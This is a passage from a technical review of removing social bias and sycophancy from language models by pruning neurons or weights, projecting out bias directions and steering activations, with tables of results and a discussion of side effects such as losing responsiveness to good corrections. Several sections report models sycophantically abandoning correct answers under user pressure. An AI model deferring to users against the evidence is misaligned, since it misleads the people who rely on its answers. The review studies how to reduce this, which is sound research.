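Accuracy on new questions from the same dataset rose for all three newer models tested. Averaged over six datasets, the gain was 3.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.6 for Mistral 7B and 4.2 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, rose from 75.2% to 82.4%. The result was stable even though only ten examples were used to choose among hundreds of combinations of layer and percentage. Across five random sets of examples, BoolQ accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

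This is evidence of transfer to new questions but not to new datasets, because Ali and colleagues prune a separate model for each dataset and do not report how the one pruned for BoolQ performs on the others. The closest comparison in Ma and colleagues' study is the test on other products, where pruning also worked fairly well.

The pruned neurons also may not have carried shortcuts. The experiments include no test like HANS, in which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. If Llama answered "no" too often on BoolQ, pruning might have raised accuracy just by making "yes" more likely. The random-pruning control left accuracy the same to two decimal places in 12 of the 18 comparisons, which is puzzling because zeroing a substantial share of a layer would normally change at least a few answers. The control may have removed fewer neurons, or neurons in a layer that mattered less.

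### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the studies measure success. Pruning the neurons chosen on other situations removed 37% of the racial price gap, which Ma and colleagues treat as limited success because the ideal is no gap. In the copying study, any rise in accuracy counts as a success. For OPT-350M, average accuracy over the 18 tasks rose from about 36% to 41%, so pruning removed about 7% of all errors. Many of those errors had nothing to do with copying, so the share of copying errors removed was probably larger. But the figures do not show that copying neurons transfer better than neurons linked to race.

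Accuracy does have one advantage over the SMD, which is that damaging a model usually makes its score worse.

Whether pruning on one kind of prompt reduces bias on another may also depend on the kind of bias. A model could copy an answer from an example in much the same way whether it is counting vowels or forming plurals. But a name could affect a price through an association with wealth and the hours suggested for skiing through an association with leisure, and these associations may depend on different neurons.

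More varied selection data is a less likely explanation. Ma and colleagues did use nine prompts from three situations, while the copying study used a single artificial task. Variety also helped consistency training transfer to unseen cues, but in that method every example added to the training. In Ma and colleagues' design, each added prompt can only remove units from the selected set.

The studies also score neurons differently. Ali and colleagues measure a neuron's effect on the answer in both of their studies, while Ma and colleagues measure its activity. To find out which difference matters most, researchers could score neurons by their effect on the price, prune sets of equal size from each situation, and measure the racial gap and general ability in all four situations.

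### Who should be responsible for the bias

Ma and colleagues argue from their results that the law should make deployers, the companies that apply a model to a particular task, responsible for bias as well as developers. A developer could remove racial bias once for every user if a few neurons caused it everywhere. But if the bias depends on context, the developer would have to anticipate every use and may lack the private data needed to test it. Co-author Julian Nyarko adds in Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models* that there are good reasons to hold developers accountable for some of the harm.

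Ma and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which gives deployers extra duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, and *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over software that screens job applicants. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must face claims that its software unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies. The case concerns a supplier, since Workday sells the software to the employers who use it. But Workday knows that its customers use the product for hiring, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that its model is used this way. The case therefore fits the argument that responsibility should depend on knowledge of the use, but it does not settle what duties such a developer has.

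The pruning experiment on its own only weakly supports the conclusion. It covers one model, one kind of racial bias and two ways of choosing units, and it includes no hiring prompts, although Stanford Law School lists hiring among the contexts studied. Even the least specific neuron pruning removed over a third of the price gap, and a developer could pass that benefit on to every deployer. Other methods, such as removing a direction that represents race, may transfer differently.

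Results could also differ for other models and other biases. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small models choose which of two first names better fitted a sentence. Of the four traits they studied, gender had the largest effect and race the smallest, and in two models the preference for white-associated names was slightly reversed. The biases were strongly correlated with one another in some models, but only a few were in others. A repair that transfers between biases in one model may therefore not transfer between them in another.

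Some evidence also favours reducing bias in the pretrained model itself. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, compared bias in pretrained models with bias after they were adapted to a task by prompting. The two were strongly correlated for gender and age (0.94 or higher) and less so for religion (0.69 or higher). None of the prompts meant to reduce bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. This is a problem for deployers who use a model through an API, because they can change the prompt but usually cannot prune the weights.

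A stronger argument for involving deployers relies on the model's answers rather than on claims about neurons. Salinas and colleagues found that other details in the prompt sometimes widened the price gap, though an estimated value did not. They recommend testing for bias both during development and when a company deploys a model. They add that a gap between names may count as disparate impact under American law, meaning an unequal effect without a sound justification. Whether a justification exists depends on the decision, which the deployer usually knows most about.

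## Removing a bias direction from the weights

Zeroing a head or a neuron removes everything it does, not only its part in a bias. Projection instead removes one direction from the model's activations and leaves every head and neuron in place. A developer can do this by editing the activations at run time, or permanently by changing the weights. The main experiments on hiring decisions and sycophancy used run-time edits, while two studies of gender stereotypes changed the weights.

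### Estimating and removing a direction

Let h be the model's vector for one token after some layer. To find a direction for gender, researchers run the model on prompts about women and prompts about men, and average the vectors within each group. The bias direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Another way to find v is to train a linear classifier to predict the group from h and use its weight vector. The two directions can differ because the classifier also gives weight to coordinates that only help it cancel out noise.

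The product v · h measures how far h extends along v. Projection subtracts that part:

h' = h − (v · h) v

After this step, v · h' is zero for every token. *No Training Wheels* (2025) applies the formula to dataset shortcuts at run time, at every layer and token position. It calculates the direction as the average difference between examples of the same class that differ in the shortcut feature, such as water birds photographed against different backgrounds.

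### Making the removal permanent

The vector h is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each attention and feed-forward layer adds its output. If none of these contributions has a part along v, the total has none either. Each output comes from multiplying by a matrix W, so a developer can replace every such matrix with

W' = (I − vvᵀ) W

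where I is the identity matrix. For any input x, W'x = Wx − (v · Wx) v, which is the projection formula applied to what the layer would have written. The embeddings and any constant offsets need the same change. This is weight orthogonalisation, and the edited model has the same size and speed as the original.

The permanent edit matches the run-time one only if v is the same at every layer. If each layer has its own direction, editing a layer's matrix removes that direction from what the layer adds to the residual stream, but not from what earlier layers have already added.

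Zeroing a neuron deletes one whole column of a feed-forward layer's W, while orthogonalisation removes only the part of each column that lies along v.

### What overlapping directions cost

Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). Then v · h = 3, and

h' = (5, 0) − 3 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

A task that reads the first coordinate now gets 3.2 instead of 5. The loss is 36% because the cosine between (1, 0) and v is 0.6, and 0.6² = 0.36. A task that reads the second coordinate now gets −2.4 instead of 0. A neuron that adds (1, 0) to the stream would add (0.64, −0.48) after the edit and nothing after zeroing.

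Vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. Removing one direction from a large model should therefore barely affect unrelated abilities. The damage is mainly to concepts that the model represents in a similar direction, and it grows with the number of directions removed.

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, compared the two kinds of removal in four small, older models. One version zeroed 20 attention heads. The other used projection at run time to remove only the four directions in each head's output that changed most when "he" became "she". In GPT-2, the average difference in probability between the two pronouns fell from 15.3 points to 10.5 with zeroing and 9.8 with projection. Perplexity rose from 71 to 96 with zeroing but only to 76 with projection.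 Jahan used the same dataset to choose the heads, estimate the directions and measure the gap, and scores on StereoSet did not improve consistently. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much the edit harms language modeling than of how much it reduces bias.

### What theory guarantees

Projecting out the difference of means gives both groups the same average activation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages across all groups are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. The result covers convex losses, including cross-entropy.

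The first half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector. With a convex loss, spreading scores around their average can't lower the expected loss. A classifier with the same average score for every group therefore does no better than one that gives everyone the same score.

Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups its formula reduces to

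h' = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ = μ₁ − μ₀, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Like plain projection, LEACE moves each vector along the line between the group averages, but it uses all the coordinates to decide how far.

For example, suppose the groups differ on average only in the first of two coordinates. Both coordinates have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Plain projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second, which gives a mean squared change of 0.19.

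Non-linear traces of the concept can survive the edit. Suppose that, along some direction, every member of group A now has a value of 0, while two thirds of group B have −1 and one third have 2. Both averages are 0, but a neuron that activates only above 1 would respond only to members of group B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can be informative when judged by rankings instead of expected loss. In this example, a random member of B ranks below a random member of A two thirds of the time. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every non-linear classifier without destroying other information.

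"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tested the method on BERT's vectors for short biographies. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender no better than chance. A separate classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its typical gap in accuracy between men and women in the same profession fell from 20 percentage points to 8. Retraining this classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 16 points. This is consistent with LEACE's theorem, because the method equalises the average vectors of men and women overall, but not within each profession.

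Even the smallest possible edit can make a model's predictions much worse if they depend on the removed concept. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. An older method that gives the same guarantee with a larger edit raised the loss to 3.24.

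### Race in admissions and hiring decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to accept or reject invented applicants whose names suggested their race. Each model decided on every profile four times, with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a white name, and they took the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for accept, 0 for reject). The bias score is 100 times the average standard deviation across profiles and runs from 0 to 50.

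They searched for a subspace, a set of directions rather than a single one, where copying that part of the activations from one applicant's prompt into another's should change the decision the same way swapping the names would. The best subspaces had 500 dimensions out of 2,048 in Gemma and 1,000 out of 3,072 in Llama.

Both repairs edited the activations at run time, at one layer and only on the last token of the prompt. One projected out the subspace, and the other replaced the activations within it with their average over applicants of all races. Each cell gives the bias score, then the change in the overall acceptance rate in percentage points.

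| Model and task | Original | Averaging | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 / +5.0 | 2.6 / +7.6 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 / +2.3 | 0.0 / −64.4 |
| Llama, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 / +1.1 | 9.5 / −12.7 |
| Llama, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 / −12.5 | 0.0 / −69.4 |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. It reduced Llama's bias by 33% in admissions but reversed its direction, so that the model now favoured white applicants over Asian ones. In hiring, it made Llama's bias worse. The two perfect scores of 0.0 come from models that rejected every applicant.

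Projecting out a random subspace of the same size also made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks. An edit this large removes about a quarter of the squared length of an average unrelated direction, so some damage is unsurprising.

Nguyen and Tan then tested Gemma's admissions subspace in other settings. In hiring, averaging lowered the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, but projecting out a random subspace at the same layer also lowered it, to 4.0. When the profile was a bulleted list instead of running text, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire vector did almost as well (5.1). Some transfers worked better in the opposite direction. For example, a subspace found with bulleted lists lowered the bias score on running text from 10.9 to 6.4 with little change in the acceptance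 rate. None of Llama's subspaces worked in a new setting.

These results resemble those of Ma and colleagues, whose pruned neurons also reduced racial bias less in new situations.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had more success with larger models and a smaller edit. They asked models whether to interview job candidates, using real résumés with different names. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the four open models showed almost no bias. Bias appeared when the prompts also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, whereas Nguyen and Tan's Gemma favoured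 white and Asian applicants.

Karvonen and Marks estimated one direction for race and one for gender at each layer from the difference of means, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. At run time, they moved every token's activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

h' = h − (v · h − b) v

where b is the average of v · μ₁ and v · μ₀. Suppose the groups have average values of 10 and 14 along v. Projection moves both to 0, far from anything the later layers normally receive. The midpoint edit moves both to 12, a shift of only 2. In early tests, projecting to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, although it worked in Gemma 2 27B and Mistral.

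The midpoint edit reduced all the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. The directions came from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, so the experiment tested whether the edit transferred to new prompts. The edit also worked when the only hint of race was membership in the alumni group of a college such as Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown.

The loss of general knowledge varied by model. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

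Several differences could explain why this edit transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's. Karvonen and Marks used models about four to thirteen times as large and derived their directions from a varied set of scenarios rather than one prompt format. They also edited every layer and token, but only along two directions. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

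### Cue-induced biases

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven of the cues that Chua and colleagues collected, in five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each bias, they took questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and computed the direction d as the average activation when the model gave in to the cue minus the average when it resisted.

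They then subtracted a fixed amount of d from the last token's activation at every layer:

h' = h − αd

This is steering, the run-time edit that matched head removal in BiasGym. Unlike steering, projection moves an activation further when the activation has a larger component along d.

Steering lowered the rate of biased answers by up to 42 percentage points at the most effective strengths. Those strengths were chosen without a limit on the damage to other answers, so Gupta and colleagues also chose a strength for each model that preserved at least 90% of the answers that the cue had not biased.

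| Model | Biased errors corrected (%) | Correct answers kept despite the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.1 | 94.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.7 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6 | 97.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 96.4 |

A random direction of the same strength corrected less than 5% of errors. The net benefit of steering can still be small. If Mistral followed the misleading cue on 100 questions and answered another 100 correctly despite it, steering would correct about 13 wrong answers and make about 10 correct answers wrong. On the same questions without any cue, steering made 2–6% of the models' correct answers wrong, compared with 1% for a random direction. Where misleading cues are rare, these losses could outweigh the gain.

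Each direction worked best on its own bias, but much of the effect transferred to other biases. At the strength that corrected the most errors, a bias's own direction fixed 29% of them in Llama, and the directions for other biases fixed 22% on average. For Qwen, the figures were 19% and 13%. Biases that produce similar behaviour can have different directions. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and a planted earlier answer had a cosine of −0.25, so they pointed slightly away from each other.

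The models also gave only single-letter answers. In a pilot experiment with step-by-step reasoning, the bias directions were much weaker and largely unrelated to those from single-letter answers, so the same edit may do little to reduce bias in a model that reasons before it answers.

### Results from changed weights

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, reduced gender stereotypes in LLaMA models by multiplying the feed-forward output matrices in about a third of the layers by a projection matrix. Unlike full orthogonalisation, this edit leaves the attention layers and the remaining feed-forward layers able to write gender information to the residual stream. It also removes many directions per edited layer, 256 in the 7B model.

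To measure the effect, they gave the model prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and fitted the equation

P(he) − P(she) = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

Here x_s measures the gender stereotype attached to the word, and x_f measures the gender in its definition. Both range from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard" has x_s = 0.6 and x_f = 0. An ideal edit would reduce a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged, so that the model still predicts "he" after "king".

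In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) replaced the projection with LEACE. They also tried a dual version that preserves the directions most closely linked to factual gender.

| Model | Stereotype, a_s | Factual gender, a_f | Perplexity | School science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 | 0.320 | 26.1 | 69.1 |
| with projection | −0.005 | 0.038 | 28.9 | 68.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 | 0.316 | 19.5 | 73.9 |
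| with projection | 0.185 | 0.251 | 20.1 | 67.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.322 | 19.7 | 72.6 |
| with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 19.7 | 71.3 |
| with the dual version | 0.119 | 0.206 | 19.9 | 71.2 |

In LLaMA 7B, the projection eliminated the measured stereotype and almost all of the model's use of factual gender. This loss, which also occurs in the worked example because the directions overlap, barely shows in perplexity or in scores on science questions. In Llama 2 13B, the dual version preserved 64% of the factual signal instead of 49%, but it left more of the stereotype (49% instead of 40%).

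The overlap was hard to avoid because the stereotype spanned many directions. In one layer of Llama 2 13B, the dual version removed 712 directions and kept 12. This eliminated 99.6% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

All these coefficients come from professions not used for the edit. The edit reduced bias less on other tests. In LLaMA 7B, where a_s fell to about zero, the StereoSet gender score only fell from 0.72 to 0.69. On WinoBias, where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 40 to 32 points.

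The edit also carried over between languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model using German prompts and tested its translations into Czech. The gap in translation quality between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical professions fell from 26 to 15 points, but the gap between male and female professions rose from 2 to 22.

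## Losses that standard benchmarks do not show

A debiased model can keep its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and still lose a useful behaviour that resembles the bias. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) covers the debiasing of diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It checked for side effects in the usual way, with tests of school mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge. One model, LLaDA, had no significant loss on the last two. But a model can pass all three tests without having to accept an expert's correction or know that a law applies to one group and not another.

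### Choosing weights by their predicted effect

Shapira and colleagues tested whether fixing sycophancy also makes a model ignore good information. They looked for the weights behind sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B using a method from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which gives every weight two scores.

Both scores start from the loss ℓ of an answer, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Setting a weight w to zero changes this loss by about

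Δ(w) = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

This first-order estimate assumes the loss keeps changing at its current rate until w = 0. If w = 0.2 and the rate is −0.5, then Δ = 0.1, so removing the weight should make the answer about 10% less likely.

The pruning score is the average of Δ over sycophantic answers. Removing a weight with a high score should make those answers less likely. The preservation score is the average of |Δ| over answers that should stay the same. It uses the absolute value because removing a weight might raise the loss of one neutral answer by 0.1 and lower that of another by 0.1. The average of Δ would then be zero even though both answers were disturbed.

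Shapira and colleagues computed the pruning score from 512 examples in which the model gave up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong option or doubted the right one. They computed the preservation score from 256 ordinary instructions and 256 factual questions without a cue. Neither set contained correct suggestions from the user or claims from anyone else.

In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores, or about 350,000 weights across Llama. They ranked the others by pruning score within their matrix, then zeroed the 1,000 with the highest ranks in the whole model, roughly one weight in ten million. The scores are estimates that ignore interactions between weights, so they were used only to choose which weights to prune. The results below come from running the pruned models.

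### Less sycophancy with similar benchmark scores

The table shows how often the user's influence made each model give up a correct answer, in percent. None of the questions had been used to choose the weights.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| New dataset, same wording | 58.9 | 39.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
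| More natural wording | 54.2 | 35.7 | 53.5 | 31.6 |
| User hopes for a certain answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| User objects after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| User gives a reason for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

Pruning removed between a third and three fifths of the sycophancy and worked about as well on new wordings as on the original ones. A system prompt asking Llama not to be overly agreeable reduced sycophancy further on one measure, to 21.8%, but also cut MMLU accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9%, while pruning left it at 57.7%.

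Across 12 tests of reading, knowledge, programming and learning from examples, Llama's average fell from 64.8% to 64.4% and Qwen's stayed at 57.4%. Qwen's scores still fell on some tests, including by 3.6 points on MMLU and 3.7 on a test of Python programming. Gains of 4 and 6 points on two other tests offset these losses, but those tests had only 100 questions each, so the gains could be due to chance.

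Those two tests replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary words such as "foo", whose meaning the model had to work out from examples in the prompt. Both pruned models did this about as well as before pruning, so they had not lost the general ability to use information in a prompt.

As a control, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random weights of similar magnitude from the same matrices. No sycophancy rate in the table changed by more than half a point, so the choice of weights clearly mattered. But this control is weak. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that random pruning at this scale does almost nothing, because very few individual weights are important. A stronger control would zero 1,000 weights that matter for some unrelated ability.

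### Fewer corrections accepted

Shapira and colleagues then gave the pruned models claims from apparently reliable sources, such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. Some claims corrected a wrong answer and others contradicted a right one. The effect of a claim is the change in the log-odds of the answer t that it supports:

shift = logit P(t | claim) − logit P(t | no claim), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

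Each cell gives the shift before and after pruning.

| Claim | Made by | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, after a wrong answer | the user | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Correct, after a wrong answer | a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Wrong, after a correct answer | the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Wrong, after a correct answer | a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

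If Llama initially gives the correct option a probability of 1%, a shift of 6.14 raises this to 82%, and the model changes its answer. With a shift of 2.86, the probability reaches only 15%, and the model probably still answers incorrectly.

In Llama, pruning reduced the useful effect of a reliable source's correct claim by 53%, but the harmful effect of a user's wrong claim by only 35%. Llama also became worse at telling sources apart. Before pruning, a wrong claim moved it 0.90 further if it came from a reliable source than if it came from the user. After pruning, the difference was only 0.25. Pruning was more selective in Qwen, where the effect of the reliable source's correct claim fell by 25% and that of the user's wrong claim by 42%.

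Pruning also weakened the models' response to a reliable source that doubted a wrong answer without giving the right one, by 15% in Llama and 34% in Qwen. In nearly every condition, both pruned models changed their answers less often, whether the change would have helped or hurt. Consistency training had a similar side effect in Gupta, Zhang and Jin's experiment.

### How far the two behaviours share weights

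Shapira and colleagues repeated the weight selection using claims from reliable sources in place of sycophantic answers. The new set shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Two random sets of 1,000 weights would almost never share a weight. Two sycophancy sets selected using different examples shared 85% of their weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen. A set chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1% with the sycophancy set, so the overlap between the reliable-source and sycophancy sets doesn't come from answering factual questions in general.

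Most of the sycophancy weights were not in the reliable-source set. Pruning only the sycophancy weights outside that set might reduce sycophancy and do less harm to the acceptance of corrections, but the experiment did not test this. Another option is to add accepted corrections to the examples that the method protects. Shapira and colleagues deliberately left these out to see whether pruning for one behaviour would affect the other. They expect that separating the two behaviours will probably require further training.

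The repair also did not extend consistently to other forms of sycophancy. The rate of overly positive feedback on users' work rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. The rate at which the models reversed a moral judgement under pressure fell from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen. Random pruning alone raised the feedback scores by 4 to 5 points, so changes of this size are weak evidence of any effect.

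### The same pattern in unpruned models

Models that adopt fewer of a user's suggestions also tend to adopt fewer suggestions from more credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted far fewer of the user's suggestions than Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted only 27% of them, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. A test that measures only sycophancy would make Opus 5 look clearly better.

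Opus 5 might simply hold its first answers more firmly. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy. In four frontier models, prompts that warned against deferring to the user reduced both deference and responsiveness to credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

Another experiment suggests why the two behaviours go together. The models agreed with users about as often when told that only an independent grader would read the answer, which is evidence against the idea that they agree to please the user. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, and when the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, they chose the source's answer more often than the user's. The models seem to treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much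 weight, so a repair that makes them discount claims in general will also make them discount good evidence.

### Vaguer answers in conversation

Multiple-choice tests can't detect a decline in the quality of a model's writing. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) studied social bias in multi-turn conversations with Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the replies for bias, with Claude as a second judge. The researchers then used integrated gradients to find the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the ratings.

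Their own method temporarily turns these neurons down, depending on how much bias has appeared in the conversation. Permanently zeroing the neurons, which they tested for comparison, made the replies shorter, less specific and off-topic, even when the prompt was neutral. In the table, knowledge is the share of replies that retained what the model knew, and faithfulness is the share of claims that were true. The best score for both is 1.

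| Treatment of the neurons | Knowledge | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently zeroed | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Temporarily turned down | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it doesn't directly measure the loss from permanent pruning. Nadeem and colleagues report that their temporary method improved knowledge and faithfulness over the original model, so that loss is probably smaller than the gaps in the table. They give no figures for the length of replies. The printed formula for the temporary method turns the neurons down least when bias is highest, so it probably lacks a minus sign.

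Permanent pruning did reduce bias. In Mistral, it lowered the average share of biased replies across six kinds of conversation from 44% to 33%, while the temporary method lowered it to 23%. A developer who checked only this figure and a multiple-choice benchmark could miss the decline in writing quality. Exam questions revealed lost knowledge after Gamboa and colleagues zeroed neurons, but they would not show whether a reply was vague or off-topic.

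### Group differences that matter

Reducing social bias can make a model ignore differences between groups that it should take into account. For example, compulsory military service in the United States has applied only to men, and an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness".

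They wrote eight tests, including one on American law. Each has 1,000 questions where the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should be treated the same. The two scores are

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + D)

where A is the number of questions of the first kind on which the model picks the right group, and D is the number of questions of the second kind on which it wrongly singles out either group. A model that always treats groups alike has a DiffAware of 0. One that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, has a DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5.

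Most fairness benchmarks would not detect that a model had lost the ability to recognize when groups should be treated differently. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two such benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on Wang and colleagues' new tests of this ability.

Wang and colleagues tested three larger models with four prompts meant to remove bias, and the models' difference awareness scores (DiffAware) fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, once given such a prompt, that neither sex was. The main exception was a test about asylum claims. The tests include no medical questions, but Wang and colleagues cite Zink and colleagues (2024), who found that medical models that ignore race can be worse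 at correcting for racial disparities.

These results come from prompts, which do not change the model's weights. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested edits to BERT itself and measured how many common-sense facts about men and women, such as that mothers give birth, the model still predicted as before.

| Method | StereoSet gender score (0.5 is neutral) | Language modelling score | Facts unchanged (%) |
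|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 84.2 | 100 |
| INLP (removes gender directions repeatedly) | 0.57 | 80.6 | 66.7 |
| SentenceDebias (removes a gender subspace) | 0.59 | 84.2 | 70.8 |
| FAST | 0.51 | 86.3 | 95.8 |

SentenceDebias left the language modelling score unchanged and barely reduced bias, but it changed the model's prediction for 29% of the facts. Chen and colleagues' method, FAST, adds a small network to one layer and trains it to equalise specific stereotypes. Its loss also penalises changes to the model's other predictions about each group, which probably explains why it kept more of the facts. The test may be small, since most reported percentages are multiples of 1/48.

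Pruning could also damage difference awareness, the ability to recognize when groups should be treated differently, because it depends partly on identifiable neurons. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models questions about affirmative action, each labeled as calling for equal or different treatment. For each question, they found the 100 neurons per layer that responded most strongly to the correct label. Zeroing these neurons when the label called for different treatment lowered DiffAware by 17% on average, far more than zeroing random neurons did. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models ignored the label. The experiment did not test a debiased model, so it is unknown whether pruning to reduce stereotypes would remove the same neurons.

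A model can have a low DiffAware score even if it is able to tell when group differences matter. Zhang and colleagues had models decide whether group differences mattered before answering the question. This two-step method gave the highest DiffAware score of five prompting methods in 28 of 40 comparisons. If a debiased model does badly when asked directly but well in two steps, debiasing has probably changed its default behaviour more than its knowledge.

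### What a side-effect test should include

A test of side effects should measure the bias and the most similar useful behaviour on the same model, before and after the repair.

| Bias to reduce | Behaviour to keep | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | accepting well-supported corrections | a reliable source corrects a wrong answer |
| Social bias | recognising relevant group differences | a legal question where groups have different rights |
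| Dataset shortcut | answering correctly when the shortcut works | the half of HANS where the overlap rules are right |

Debiasing should change useful behaviour much less than it changes the bias. Pruning Llama for sycophancy did the opposite, removing more of its response to good corrections than of its response to bad suggestions. Qwen did better but still lost a quarter of its response to good corrections.

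The test also needs open-ended replies to neutral prompts. Raters who don't know which model wrote each reply could compare the edited and unedited models' replies for accuracy, relevance and detail. Standard benchmarks are still useful, but researchers should use enough questions to detect a loss of a few points and report scores for each task. Besides random pruning, studies should include a control that removes the same number of parts, chosen because they matter for something unrelated to bias.

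Someone also has to decide which responses are useful. The case is clear when a textbook corrects a factual mistake, but it is less clear how far a model should trust a user who claims to be an expert. People also disagree about affirmative action, one of the subjects Wang and colleagues test. Researchers should therefore report results on questions with a factual answer, such as what the law allows, separately from results on questions that depend on values.

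## What ordinary compression does to bias

Companies usually prune or distil a model to make it cheaper to run, without looking for the parts that carry a bias. The effects of this ordinary compression are a useful baseline for deliberate debiasing. Ordinary pruning often zeroes half of a model's weights, whereas Shapira and colleagues zeroed a thousand. The studies in this section measure social bias, except for one on repairing distilled models.

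### Three ways to choose which weights to remove

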